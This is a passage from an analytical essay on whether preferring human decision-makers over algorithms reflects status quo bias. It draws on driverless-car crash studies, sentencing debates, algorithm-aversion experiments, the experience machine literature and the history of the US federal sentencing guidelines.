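Even the comparison he asks for can support opposite conclusions. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors miss 14 of every 100 cancers in black patients and 11 in white patients, while a model misses 10 and 4. The model misses fewer cancers in both groups, but the gap between them is twice as wide. Someone who objects to the gap and someone who objects to missed cancers will disagree about the model, although each applies the same standard to it as to doctors.

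Cohen also thinks that people rarely ask what justifies the privileged position of the present arrangement. He imagines a hotel with a sunny pool deck, and a neighbour who wants to add ten floors to the hotel next door. Saying that the neighbour would "block your sun" assumes that the first hotel was entitled to the sun. One could equally say that stopping the work would deprive the neighbour of a right to improve her building. Judges and managers likewise hold the power to decide because they had it first. On this view, someone who wants to leave decisions with humans needs to give reasons, just as someone who wants to move them elsewhere does.

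Cohen's rule works against the supporter who calls software biased or opaque without checking whether human decision-makers are any better. It has little force against the strict supporter, who objects to the machine because it is a machine. She can apply that objection equally to the status quo and still prefer it, because a human decides there.

### Banning human drivers

Driving is the easiest case for the critics. Nearly everyone agrees that a good driver gets there without hurting people, and few pedestrians feel they are owed a human driver. A writer for UnHerd (2019) notes that more than a million people die on the world's roads every year, and doubts that the public would let driverless cars kill even a tenth as many. Jonathan Adkins, who runs the Governors Highway Safety Association in the United States, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*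 that people have expected these vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record.

An article in The Conversation concludes that governments should ban human drivers once robot drivers are safe enough for the roads in large numbers. It acknowledges that many people enjoy driving, but notes that many also enjoy smoking, which governments ban in public places to protect others. Vikram Bhargava and Brian Berkey argue the case more carefully in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They assume that driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well and impose less risk of death and injury on others. Their main premise is that if two means to an end are equally available, effective and costly, nobody may choose the one that is significantly riskier for other people.

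They defend this premise by comparing it to the case against drunk driving. They think drunk driving is wrong because it exposes others to extra risk when the driver could have reached the same place sober with only modest inconvenience. In their view, someone who insists on driving when a safer car would drive her there for the same money does the same kind of thing, with even less excuse. They count even a 5 or 10 percent increase in risk as significant when it falls on a large population. They argue that the pleasure of driving doesn't justify the added risk, any more than the pleasure of alcohol justifies drunk driving, and that enthusiasts could still use racetracks.

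Bhargava and Berkey say that if the four conditions held, the state could ban the sale of new ordinary cars for public roads. They would not ban driving at once, because many people couldn't afford to replace the cars they own. This sensible allowance for switching costs delays the change without defeating it. The argument doesn't depend on who drives now, so they don't need to accuse anyone of bias.

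### The crash record

Crash records can now partly settle whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, at least for Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, from Waymo's own safety research, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from reports that federal regulators require, and used state police data to estimate how often humans crash in the same places, on the same kinds of road and in the same kinds of vehicle.

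Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The biggest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). Waymo did not do significantly worse than humans in any of the 11 types of crash. Waymo sums up the result as 79 percent fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal (2026).

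A company's study of its own cars needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has made one in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. Robotaxi companies must report tiny scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the account of each robotaxi incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Collision Repair Mag gives the human total as 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower.

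The researchers' method involves judgement, but probably not enough to reverse the result. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss some 140 incidents. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), breaks the result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and average human drivers in the study would have had about two crashes over that distance.

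The record has several gaps:

- It covers one company on city streets. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them in the study period, and other operators publish too little about their mileage for anyone to calculate a rate.
- Some of the difference in injuries arises because robotaxis often travel empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found no passenger in about half of driverless crashes, and estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. It can't explain why Kusano and colleagues also found significantly fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and cyclists.
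- It can't yet show much about deaths. Figures that the philosopher William Ratoff (2022), in *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*, cites for the United States in 2014 work out at about one death per 93 million miles (his own figure of one per 1.08 million is a slip). At that rate, human drivers would cause less than one death over the distance that Kusano and colleagues studied.

Newer figures on Waymo's website cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The company reports about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 it estimates human drivers would have had. Nobody outside the company has yet checked this in a published study.

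Another objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called that bar "way too low" in its report on the insurance institute's study. The average includes drunk drivers, and a careful, sober driver might say that she is much safer. Ratoff puts the share of American road deaths that involve alcohol at about 30 percent. If alcohol played as large a part in all crashes, excluding alcohol-related crashes would cut the human rate from 4.06 to about 2.8 per million miles, still more than twice Waymo's.

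None of this yet meets Bhargava and Berkey's conditions. Their argument is about cars that can drive anywhere without human attention, and the insurance institute notes that no such cars exist. That future now looks fairly likely, but the argument has no consequences for someone whose town has no robotaxis.

### Would anyone ask to drive again?

Suppose driverless cars already made every trip on city streets. Anyone who wanted to bring back human drivers would have to persuade a legislature to accept about three times as many crashes, and it's hard to imagine a legislature agreeing to that.

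Some people on Planet AI would surely ask for human decision-making anyway. UnHerd reports that the Human Driving Association, which wants a constitutional right to drive, already had 10,000 members in 2019, although nobody was threatening to ban human driving. According to the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favours such a right, a Texas lawmaker proposed one for travel "using human decision-making". These campaigners live in a world where humans drive, so their views don't show what people who had never driven would want. But somebody on Planet AI would presumably discover that steering is fun, just as people with central heating still light fires. They would probably ask only for permission to drive themselves. The California bill on dismissals goes much further and would require employers to involve a human whatever the individual worker wanted.

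Ratoff defends that permission. He starts from John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which he interprets as allowing the state to legislate against an activity only if it violates other people's rights. He argues that a person who drives herself violates nobody's rights, even when a safer driverless car is available, so the state may not force her to use one.

One reply is that other people have a right not to face unnecessary risks. Ratoff thinks that only significant risks can violate it. A jogger who could have used the treadmill in his garage slightly raises the chance of knocking somebody over, but he wrongs no one. To show that driving falls below the threshold, Ratoff compares two choices. Someone who drives for fun when she could have stayed at home adds the full risk that driving imposes on others, while someone who drives to work when she could have taken a driverless car adds only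 the difference between that risk and the driverless car's smaller one. If the drive for fun violates nobody's rights, the drive to work can't either.

The argument is valid, so its success depends on whether driving for fun is morally acceptable. Ratoff finds it intuitively obvious that such driving is acceptable. Bhargava and Berkey deny this, and accept that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong even today.

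Ratoff's threshold causes another problem. He says that his argument leaves laws against drunk driving intact, because drinking adds far more risk than driving oneself does. This is surely true of very drunk drivers. But if adding *X* is acceptable, adding half of *X* must be acceptable too. A driver who has drunk enough to raise her risk by half adds only half of *X* compared with driving sober, so by Ratoff's reasoning the state couldn't stop her. Nor could it ban any amount of drinking or speeding that less than doubled the risk. Many people would sooner give up the claim that driving for fun is innocent than accept this.

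Part of the disagreement is that Ratoff considers a single trip, on which the chance of hurting anyone is tiny, while Bhargava and Berkey consider a large population, in which small extra risks add up to many deaths. A law covers everybody's trips, so the population-wide count seems the better guide to legislation, though Ratoff holds that rights normally outweigh such totals. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* takes a middle position, defending a right to drive but only on non-public roads.

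Whatever its faults, Ratoff's argument doesn't rest on mere habit. It would hold equally well on Planet AI, where it would count against a ban on manual driving, so it doesn't depend on which arrangement is already in place. But it protects a person's freedom to do something herself, even though Ratoff allows that she may have a moral duty to choose the driverless car. It doesn't support the idea that one person should have power over another because both are human.

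### Criminal sentences

The charge of habit is weaker against judges than against drivers, mainly because courts have nothing comparable to a crash rate. This is true even though a judge has no personal right to pass sentences, and so can't defend her role as Ratoff defends the driver's.

The legal scholar Vincent Chiao makes the critic's case in a collection on sentencing and AI edited by Jesper Ryberg and Julian Roberts. He says people should judge sentencing algorithms against existing courts, not against an ideal that no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a reply from Leiden in the same book, accepts that an incremental improvement on existing courts can be worth having, but argues that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what ideal it is supposed to approach.

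An invented example shows why the reply matters. Three judges would give the same burglar 12, 18 and 24 months, and he could come before any of them. An algorithm would always give him 24, which is more consistent. If the just sentence is 24 months, the judges are wrong by an average of 6 months and the algorithm is right. If the just sentence is 18 months, the judges are wrong by an average of 4 months and the algorithm by 6. The algorithm does better only if the just sentence is above 19.5 months, and people who disagree about the purpose of punishment will disagree about whether it is.

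Chiao is still right about some comparisons. If an algorithm gave the burglar 18 months every time, the three judges could not do better on average whatever the just sentence was, and they would do worse if it lay between 12 and 24. We can prefer the algorithm there without a complete theory of punishment. But most real changes would affect both the severity and the consistency of sentences, and weighing one against the other requires some view of what offenders deserve. The Leiden reply itself turns to the question of whether a human or a machine is better able to make a legitimate sentencing decision.

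Thomsen's *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020) defends automated sentencing without relying on existing courts as a standard. He argues that well-designed software would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest, and that we should therefore use the software, all else being equal. He answers objections about privacy, transparency and bias by arguing either that the software need not have the fault or that human judges have it too, which is an application of Cohen's rule.

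Thomsen sees a problem with automated sentencing that doesn't arise with self-driving cars. Engineers can train a model to predict rain because records show whether it rained. Records of past sentences show only what judges decided, and Thomsen thinks courts have systematically punished too harshly. A model trained on those records would at best reproduce the same injustice more consistently. He would have people program a theory of just punishment directly, much as the US federal sentencing guidelines turned policy into numerical ranges. The software would then be only as good as the theory, and scholars of punishment don't agree on one. Thomsen ends up doubtful because he fears that political pressure for harsher punishment would lead governments to misuse the software.

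It is easier to check whether a prediction of rearrest was right than whether a sentence was just. Even so, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed comparisons between algorithms and human judgement and found mixed results. The tools that American courts use before trial scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in one systematic review, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction. Judges often override these tools, which have had a modest effect on decisions at most. Even a good prediction of reoffending would settle only part of a sentence, since judges also consider deterrence and retribution.

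### The argument in steps

Meier's story, Cohen's rule and the case against human drivers combine into a general argument about any decision that people want to reserve for humans:

1. An AI system would make these decisions better than the humans who make them now.
2. Every objection to letting the AI decide either applies to humans too or is too weak to outweigh its better decisions.
3. If AI systems already made these decisions, nobody would ask for humans back. (This is the premise that supports the charge of habit.)
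4. Anyone who wants to keep humans now, but wouldn't ask for them back then, favours whoever is already deciding. Switching costs, some other difference between the two situations, or status quo bias must explain this.
5. Switching costs and other differences are too small to explain it.
6. So the preference for humans is status quo bias (from 3, 4 and 5).
7. So it gives no reason to reserve the decisions, and humans should hand them over (from 1, 2, 5 and 6).

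Premises 1 and 2, together with low switching costs, are enough to make the case for a handover. Bhargava and Berkey argue in roughly that way, and their conclusion wouldn't change if every driver were free of bias. The premise that nobody would ask for humans back lets the critic attribute resistance to habit instead of treating it as evidence that humans decide well. This helps with driving, where the crash record, within its limits, supports premise 1. In sentencing, premise 1 is still disputed, and attributing resistance to habit can't settle the dispute.

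The claim that nobody would ask can be read as a prediction about how people would behave. Meier's student is weak evidence for that prediction, because he invented her and put her on a planet where people can hardly conceive of manual control, so they haven't rejected it after considering it. Survey experiments and real cases of automation can provide better evidence.

The claim may instead mean that nobody would have a good reason to ask for a human to decide. That is plausible for driving on city streets if the pleasure of driving doesn't count for much. But a prisoner might say that only a person who can be held accountable should take away years of his life, however accurate the software is. A critic who says this isn't a good reason is rejecting his view of what a court owes him, and she needs to do more than point out that he is used to judges.

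## Do preferences change when people are told the algorithm is already in charge?

To test the prediction that nobody would ask for humans back, psychologists can tell some people that humans already do a job and others that an algorithm does, then compare their answers. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two such studies, with 594 and 605 online participants in the United States. The researchers wanted to explain algorithm aversion, the tendency to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than the same mistakes by a person. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had been more accurate overall.

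Tariq and colleagues suspected another cause. In most such comparisons, humans are the usual choice and the algorithm is new, so people may be objecting to the change rather than to machines.

### Admissions officers and loudspeakers

Participants in the first study read that a state commission was reviewing how colleges choose students. About half read that the conventional method at an invented college was human admissions officers, and the rest read that it was a computer algorithm. Both groups read that the college had used its method for ten years, that 85 percent of the field used the same method, and that the college's system depended on it.

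The commission then tested either a human officer or the algorithm on 100 applications from former students, 30 of whom had failed to graduate. The task was to identify those 30 from the applications alone. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of them. The researchers separately varied which method was the incumbent and which was tested, and each participant read one of the four resulting versions. Participants rated how serious the mistake was, how worried they were about further use of the method, and whether the college should keep its conventional method. Finally, they chose between human officers and algorithms for the state's future admissions.

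When humans were already in charge, 55.5 percent of the people who had seen the human officer fail still recommended humans, but only 10.8 percent of those who had seen the algorithm fail recommended the algorithm, which is ordinary algorithm aversion. When the algorithm was already in charge, the figures were 18.0 percent for the failed human and 19.3 percent for the failed algorithm, so humans no longer had an advantage.

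The second study was set in a loudspeaker factory, where a human analyst or an algorithm checked 100 speakers and missed 12 of the 30 faulty ones. When humans already did the job, 48.3 percent of participants recommended the human who had failed and 6.0 percent recommended the algorithm that had failed. When an algorithm already did it, the preference reversed, with 7.2 percent recommending the human and 30.7 percent the algorithm.

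Participants could recommend only the algorithm or humans. When an incumbent algorithm had just missed half of what it was looking for, 80.7 percent recommended that humans take over admissions, and 69.3 percent recommended that they take over the factory's inspections, though these recommendations were only on paper. The critic's argument concerns an AI system that decides better than humans, but participants had no information about how well humans would have done on the same test.

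### Splitting the human advantage in two

The two studies allow a rough estimate of how much of the preference for humans depends on their already being in charge. Suppose humans have a baseline lead of *m* points, and whoever is already in charge gains another *p* points. Humans then lead by *m + p* when they are in charge and by *m − p* when the algorithm is. So *m* is half the sum of these two leads, and *p* is half their difference.

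For admissions, humans led by 44.7 points in the ordinary situation and trailed by 1.3 points when the algorithm was already in charge. That makes *m* about 22 points and *p* about 23. Tariq and colleagues did not make this split, but the last two columns below are calculated from their results. Positive numbers mean an advantage for humans.

| Measure | Human advantage, humans in place | Human advantage, algorithm in place | Part that doesn't depend on incumbency | Part that follows incumbency |
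|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions: recommended for the future (percentage points) | 44.7 | −1.3 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| Loudspeakers: recommended for the future (percentage points) | 42.4 | −23.5 | 9.5 | 32.9 |
| Admissions: willingness to keep (six-point scale) | 1.76 | −0.55 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| Loudspeakers: willingness to keep (six-point scale) | 1.95 | −0.89 | 0.53 | 1.42 |
| Admissions: leniency about the mistake (six-point scale) | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
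| Loudspeakers: leniency about the mistake (six-point scale) | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

About 150 people read each version, so sampling error alone could move each of the two admissions percentages by about six points either way. But the broad pattern is the same in both studies. When people chose who should do the job, about half or more of the human advantage depended on who already had it. When they rated how bad the mistake was, measured by the average of their seriousness and worry ratings, about two-thirds of the human advantage did not depend on this. They thought an algorithm's error was worse than the same error by a person, whichever of them already had the job.

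Tariq and colleagues suggest that this is because calling a mistake serious costs nothing, whereas replacing the method a whole system depends on could be expensive. If so, some participants who kept the algorithm did so for practical reasons, even though they thought badly of it.

The equation treats incumbency as equally helpful to both sides, but it helped humans more. Being the incumbent raised support for a failed human officer from 18.0 to 55.5 percent, a gain of 37 points, and for a failed algorithm from 10.8 to 19.3 percent, a gain of less than 9. For loudspeakers, the gains were 41 points for the human and 25 for the algorithm. The 23 and 33 points in the table are the averages of each pair of gains.

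Habit may also explain some of the preference that doesn't depend on incumbency. Participants had grown up in a country where people usually sorted college applicants, and they spent only a few minutes imagining a college where an algorithm had done it for ten years. So the 22 points in admissions are better understood as what remained after participants read a short story than as a measure of how much people value human judgement for its own sake.

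The stakes may matter. The part of people's preference that didn't depend on whether a human or an algorithm was already in charge was more than twice as large for admissions as for loudspeakers, and Tariq and colleagues note that people may resist algorithms more when the decision affects a person's life. But the two stories also differed in their error rates and in the task, which was predicting the future for admissions and spotting a present fault for loudspeakers.

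### What the participants may have assumed

Tariq and colleagues did not preregister either study, and both drew participants from the same online pool. They also acknowledge that participants could have read things into the stories. A method that most of the field has used for ten years probably works, so a person who trusts it may be reasoning from evidence, though whether people reason this way is a separate question from whether the reasoning is sound. The researchers gave no performance figures for the side that hadn't taken the test, so participants who saw the newcomer fail could reasonably guess that the incumbent was better, while those who saw the incumbent fail had to guess how the newcomer would do.

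The stories also gave people a practical reason not to switch, because the researchers described the incumbent as essential to the system. They wanted a realistic picture of a conventional method, but this means they can't separate a bias towards the incumbent from a sensible wish to avoid disruption, and so they measured the whole of what the earlier table calls pull. They also concede that describing one method as the field's usual choice may have hinted at a right answer.

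The error rates were high, with 53 percent of the failing students and 40 percent of the faulty speakers missed. Nobody would argue for leaving decisions to either an algorithm or a human that misses half the cases. A more important limitation is that neither task resembles the decisions people want to reserve for humans. An inspector looks for faulty speakers, and the officer in the test predicts which students will fail to graduate, which the college can check against its records. Someone who thinks an employer owes a dismissed worker a human decision could still be happy to let an algorithm inspect loudspeakers.

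### Judges who are not human

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) examined decisions much closer to the ones people want to reserve for humans. In September 2020, the researchers gave 1,710 Americans a story in which a decision goes against a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how each factor had affected the result. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

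Participants rated algorithms 0.47 points lower than humans on average. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised the rating by about 0.3 points. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. These participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points lower than the human, and a hearing and an understandable decision again added about 0.3 points each.

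Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset the fairness gap by having AI judges hold hearings and explain their decisions. This is true only in a limited sense, because both features raised the ratings of human judges by at least as much, though the differences in the size of the increase were small enough to be due to chance. If the effects are added together, an AI judge who does both scores about the same as a human judge who does neither. If the human judge also does both, the human again scores more than half a point higher. So the gap closes when the AI judge does both and the human judge does neither, which may well be a realistic choice where human judges are too busy to hold hearings.

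The gap was 0.35 for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for manslaughter sentencing, which is the order to expect if people object to machines mainly in moral decisions. But the first experiment was too small to distinguish differences of that size from chance, so it gives this view little support.

In the bail story, participants who had the algorithm read that an algorithm makes bail decisions in the state where police arrested John. The algorithm was already in charge, yet they thought the procedure less fair than other participants thought a judge's. The researchers did not stress this point, but it is modest evidence that some preference for humans remains when an algorithm already makes the sort of decision that matters here. Participants weren't told how long the algorithm had been deciding or how widely states used such systems, and the researchers asked whether the procedure was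 fair, not whether the state should go back to judges.

To find out what produced the gap, Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to put his case. They estimated that perceived accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap in the second experiment, thoroughness for 27 percent, understanding for 12 percent and the chance to put one's case for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on assumptions that the researchers admit they can't verify. One is that, after allowing for participants' general trust in legal authorities, nothing else affects both how accurate they think the judge is and how fair they think the procedure is.

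If the estimates are roughly right, much of the objection to AI judges is about the quality of their decisions, and better evidence could remove it. Participants who objected on those grounds resemble the supporter of the California bill who thinks that software for rating workers makes too many mistakes. But the stories had already described the human and the algorithm as equally skilled, with both predicting flight and reoffending "to a very high degree of accuracy". Many participants evidently did not believe this of the algorithm. This is a problem for studying how people feel about reserving decisions for humans when an AI judges *better*, because telling people that it does may not get them to imagine it.

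### The experience machine as an earlier case

Philosophers have argued since 2010 over what a flip of this kind means. That year Felipe De Brigard published the first experiments that swapped the starting point in Robert Nozick's story of the experience machine. In his version, the reader is already connected to the machine by mistake. An official apologises and explains, "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was," as the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes it. The reader can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to real life.

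De Brigard gave one group of students no details of their real life, told a second that they were in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and told a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent of those given no details chose reality, compared with 13 percent of the prison group and 50 percent of the Monaco group. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that each group had only 24 students.

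De Brigard did not test Nozick's own version, so the comparison has to come from other research. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students (84 percent) chose reality when they started there. That is 30 points above the 54 percent who chose it from inside the machine when given no further details. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a fall from a large majority to 13 percent, but the 13 percent comes from the prison version, where people had an excellent reason to stay that was unrelated to their starting point. Weijers warns that the students and conditions differed between the two sets of experiments, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the change in starting point.

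The philosopher Richard Rowland points out another limit of the swap in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). If people lean towards whatever is in place, putting them in the machine makes them lean towards the machine. Comparing the two answers can reveal the lean but can't show which answer is free of it, and the same problem arises with the algorithm in the loudspeaker factory.

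Weijers tried to remove status quo bias with a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. Participants advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. He had enjoyed himself far more in the machine, and now had to choose one for good. The machine was chosen by 54.5 percent of participants, compared with 16 percent in Nozick's version. Weijers later attributed about 12 of those roughly 40 points, less than a third, to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions from the story.

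Tariq and colleagues did not include a version without an incumbent. Adding one would be easy, such as one about a new state university that has never admitted anyone. If incumbency helped humans and algorithms equally, the human lead in that version would be about 22 points, halfway between the leads in the other two. If the lead were different, the split above would need correcting.

Rowland thought Boris's choice was still biased toward the machine, because it offered much more pleasure. He rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants told Boris to choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result severely flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

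The two results fit together if people value reality but will give it up for enough pleasure. Preferences for human decision-makers could work the same way. A person might want a human judge when the AI is equally accurate and accept the AI when it is much more accurate, without being inconsistent or biased. An experimenter who offers only one level of accuracy can't tell this person from someone who wants a human however accurate the AI is.

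Changes unrelated to incumbency can also shift people's answers substantially. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, and the share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 percent. The pill doesn't cut anyone off from the world, so people were arguably answering a different question. The 24-point rise is about as large as the shift Tariq and colleagues found in admissions when they changed the incumbent.

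The philosopher Basil Smith challenged De Brigard's reading more directly. He argued that people lose friends and relatives whether they leave the machine or plug into it, and that wanting to keep them is a good reason to stay put in both cases. Weijers later tested the importance of relationships by asking 140 people about a permanent place in a machine, which 42 percent thought they should accept. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already taken places in machines of their own, and 68 percent of these would accept. He concluded that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. That fits Smith's explanation but doesn't prove it, because everyone in these two surveys started in reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still takes the reversed story as support for the role of cognitive biases.

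### From a flip to a verdict

When the percentages flip, critics can fairly say that some people's preference depends on who is already in charge. Among the admissions participants, 72 percent chose humans when humans were already in charge, and 49 percent did when the algorithm was, averaged over the two versions in which the human or the algorithm failed. Because the researchers assigned people to stories at random, at least 23 percent would have answered differently in the two situations.

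The same reasoning gives bounds on how many people would not have switched. After the algorithm had failed, 89.2 percent chose humans in one world and 80.7 percent in the other. Even if the dissenters in each world were entirely different people, about 70 percent would have chosen humans in both. After the human officer had failed, at most 18 percent could have chosen humans in both. A group's preference can flip while many of its members keep theirs, so critics who cite these studies against a particular supporter of reserved decisions need to know more about her.

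When people do flip, the experimenter needs to ask what they thought had changed besides which option was already in place. Smith's answer for the machine was that their relationships were at stake. In the admissions story, participants could suppose that the algorithm had a good record and that replacing it would be costly. A flip is evidence of bias only once the experimenter has removed such reasons, or at least measured them. An experiment on an algorithm that decides about dismissals would need to give it the same record in both worlds, rule out switching costs and specify that the human managers stay in practice. It would also need to check that participants believed all this, which is harder than it sounds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the people who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study had disregarded something the story told them,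 such as that the machine worked perfectly.

A preference can be unjustified even if it stays the same whether people are told that a human or an algorithm is already in charge. Participants judged an algorithm's mistake to be worse than an identical human one in all four comparisons, which status quo bias can't fully explain. One possible justification is that an algorithm may keep making the same mistake while an officer learns from hers. If that is true of the algorithm in question, it is a reason to judge the algorithm's mistake more harshly, whichever is already in charge. But someone might also simply dislike computers in both cases, and the consistency of that dislike would not give a legislature a reason to agree with her.

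The experiments weaken one argument that supporters of reserved decisions might use, that most people want humans to decide. The people surveyed on this question usually live with human decision-makers. If the admissions participants are any guide, 72 percent support for human decisions might be closer to 49 percent after an algorithm had made them for ten years, even with the same public and the same two options.

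## Where machines or fixed rules already decided, did people ask for humans back?

The participants in these experiments had to imagine an algorithm that had been in charge for years. In three real cases, people asked for human decisions back. Federal judges in the United States worked under binding numerical rules from 1987 to 2005. In 2020 England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to adjust school-leaving grades, and in the 2010s an Australian government department let software work out which benefit claimants owed it money.

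These systems were quite different from the kind that critics of reserved decisions have in mind. The American rules were tables that judges applied by hand, and the English and Australian systems ran calculations that officials had fixed in advance. None was AI in today's sense. Two of the three failed badly, and nobody had shown that any of them judged moral questions better than people do.

### How the sentencing guidelines worked

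Federal judges once had wide freedom to choose a sentence. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, cites a 1974 study in which a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, called such powers "terrifying and intolerable". Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback think the main cause of the disparities was that judges held different philosophies of punishment.

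In 1984 Congress created the United States Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would narrow these differences. *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales* (Donohue, 2019) reports that the Commission asked two committees for drafts. One committee wanted to work out which sentences would best prevent crime, but found the task too big for its methods and deadline, and never produced a workable draft. The other tried to list every harm a crime could cause and put a number on each. One version required users to find the fourth root of the property damage. Several commissioners thought this unworkable, so the final guidelines were simpler and drew more on judges' past sentences. The Commission therefore never settled what punishment is for, the question that still divides writers on algorithmic sentencing.

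A judge using the guidelines established the facts, looked them up in the tables and found a range in months. The top of the range could exceed the bottom by no more than 25 percent, and the judge could go outside it only in limited circumstances. Donohue describes the guidelines as algorithms written by a committee instead of a programmer.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the system in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Booker of a drug offence after hearing that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine in his duffel bag. With his criminal record, that gave a sentencing range of 210 to 262 months. At a later hearing, the judge decided that Booker had probably possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge gave him 360 months, more than eight years above the highest sentence the jury's verdict allowed.

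People still decided whom to charge and which facts to believe, while the tables set the length of the sentence based on those facts. Only the sentence length had passed from judges to a fixed rule, and it was the part of the decision that judges most wanted back.

### The judges' objections

Many federal judges at first refused to follow the sentencing guidelines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Federal judges rebel over limits to sentencing power*. Donohue reports that a wide range of district judges ruled them unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld them in 1989. *Judges in Turmoil*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times editorial, doubted that any mechanical system could fully replace an experienced judge who had "seen defendants come and go".

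Some of the complaints were about results. Defence lawyers said that sentences had become harsher and that prosecutors had gained too much power, since the choice of charge now largely fixed the outcome. Judges said the tables kept them from using important facts about a defendant's background. More detailed tables could in principle have resolved some of these complaints.

José Cabranes, a federal judge, and Kate Stith, a law professor at Yale, objected on different grounds in their 1998 book *Fear of Judging*. They saw sentencing as traditionally a solemn confrontation that rested on the understanding that "only a person can pass moral judgment", an objection that better tables would not answer. Cabranes also objected on practical grounds. In a speech reported by The Dartmouth (1998), he said that the guidelines' drafters had wanted "a sentencing algorithm", and that it had made the differences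 between judges worse.

Donohue concludes that the critics objected mainly to the guidelines taking away judges' discretion, and that accuracy came second. This seems right about Stith and Cabranes. It is less clear for the judges who wanted to use what they knew about a defendant, since a judge who thinks a rule has produced the wrong sentence is complaining about both discretion and accuracy.

After nine years of binding rules, most judges do not seem to have been demanding their old powers back. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed all the judges in 1996, along with chief probation officers. Johnson and Gilbert (1997), in *U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*, found no broad support for a major overhaul, and more of those who wrote open comments were positive than opposed. Some respondents pointed out, however, that the questionnaire covered details of the guidelines and not the philosophy behind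 them.

Opposition grew again in 2003, when Congress made it harder to give lighter sentences than the guidelines specified and required reports on judges who departed from them. The Los Angeles Times' *Influential Judges' Group Urges Repeal of Tough Sentencing Guidelines* reported that the Judicial Conference, the 27-judge body that sets policy for the federal courts, voted unanimously to support repealing the new law, but not the guidelines themselves. Judge Robert Cindrich went further and gave up his lifetime appointment. The Associated Press' *Judge steps down, rips sentencing guidelines* quotes him as calling the guidelines "morally wrong" and saying of judges, "We have been sidelined."

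### A handback that few people had requested

Judges regained their discretion in 2005, but the Supreme Court ruled on different grounds from the ones they had argued. Booker and another defendant, Fanfan, relied on the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. They objected that a judge had found the facts that lengthened the sentence, using a lower standard of proof than a jury would. Five justices agreed that binding guidelines violated this right when they worked that way.

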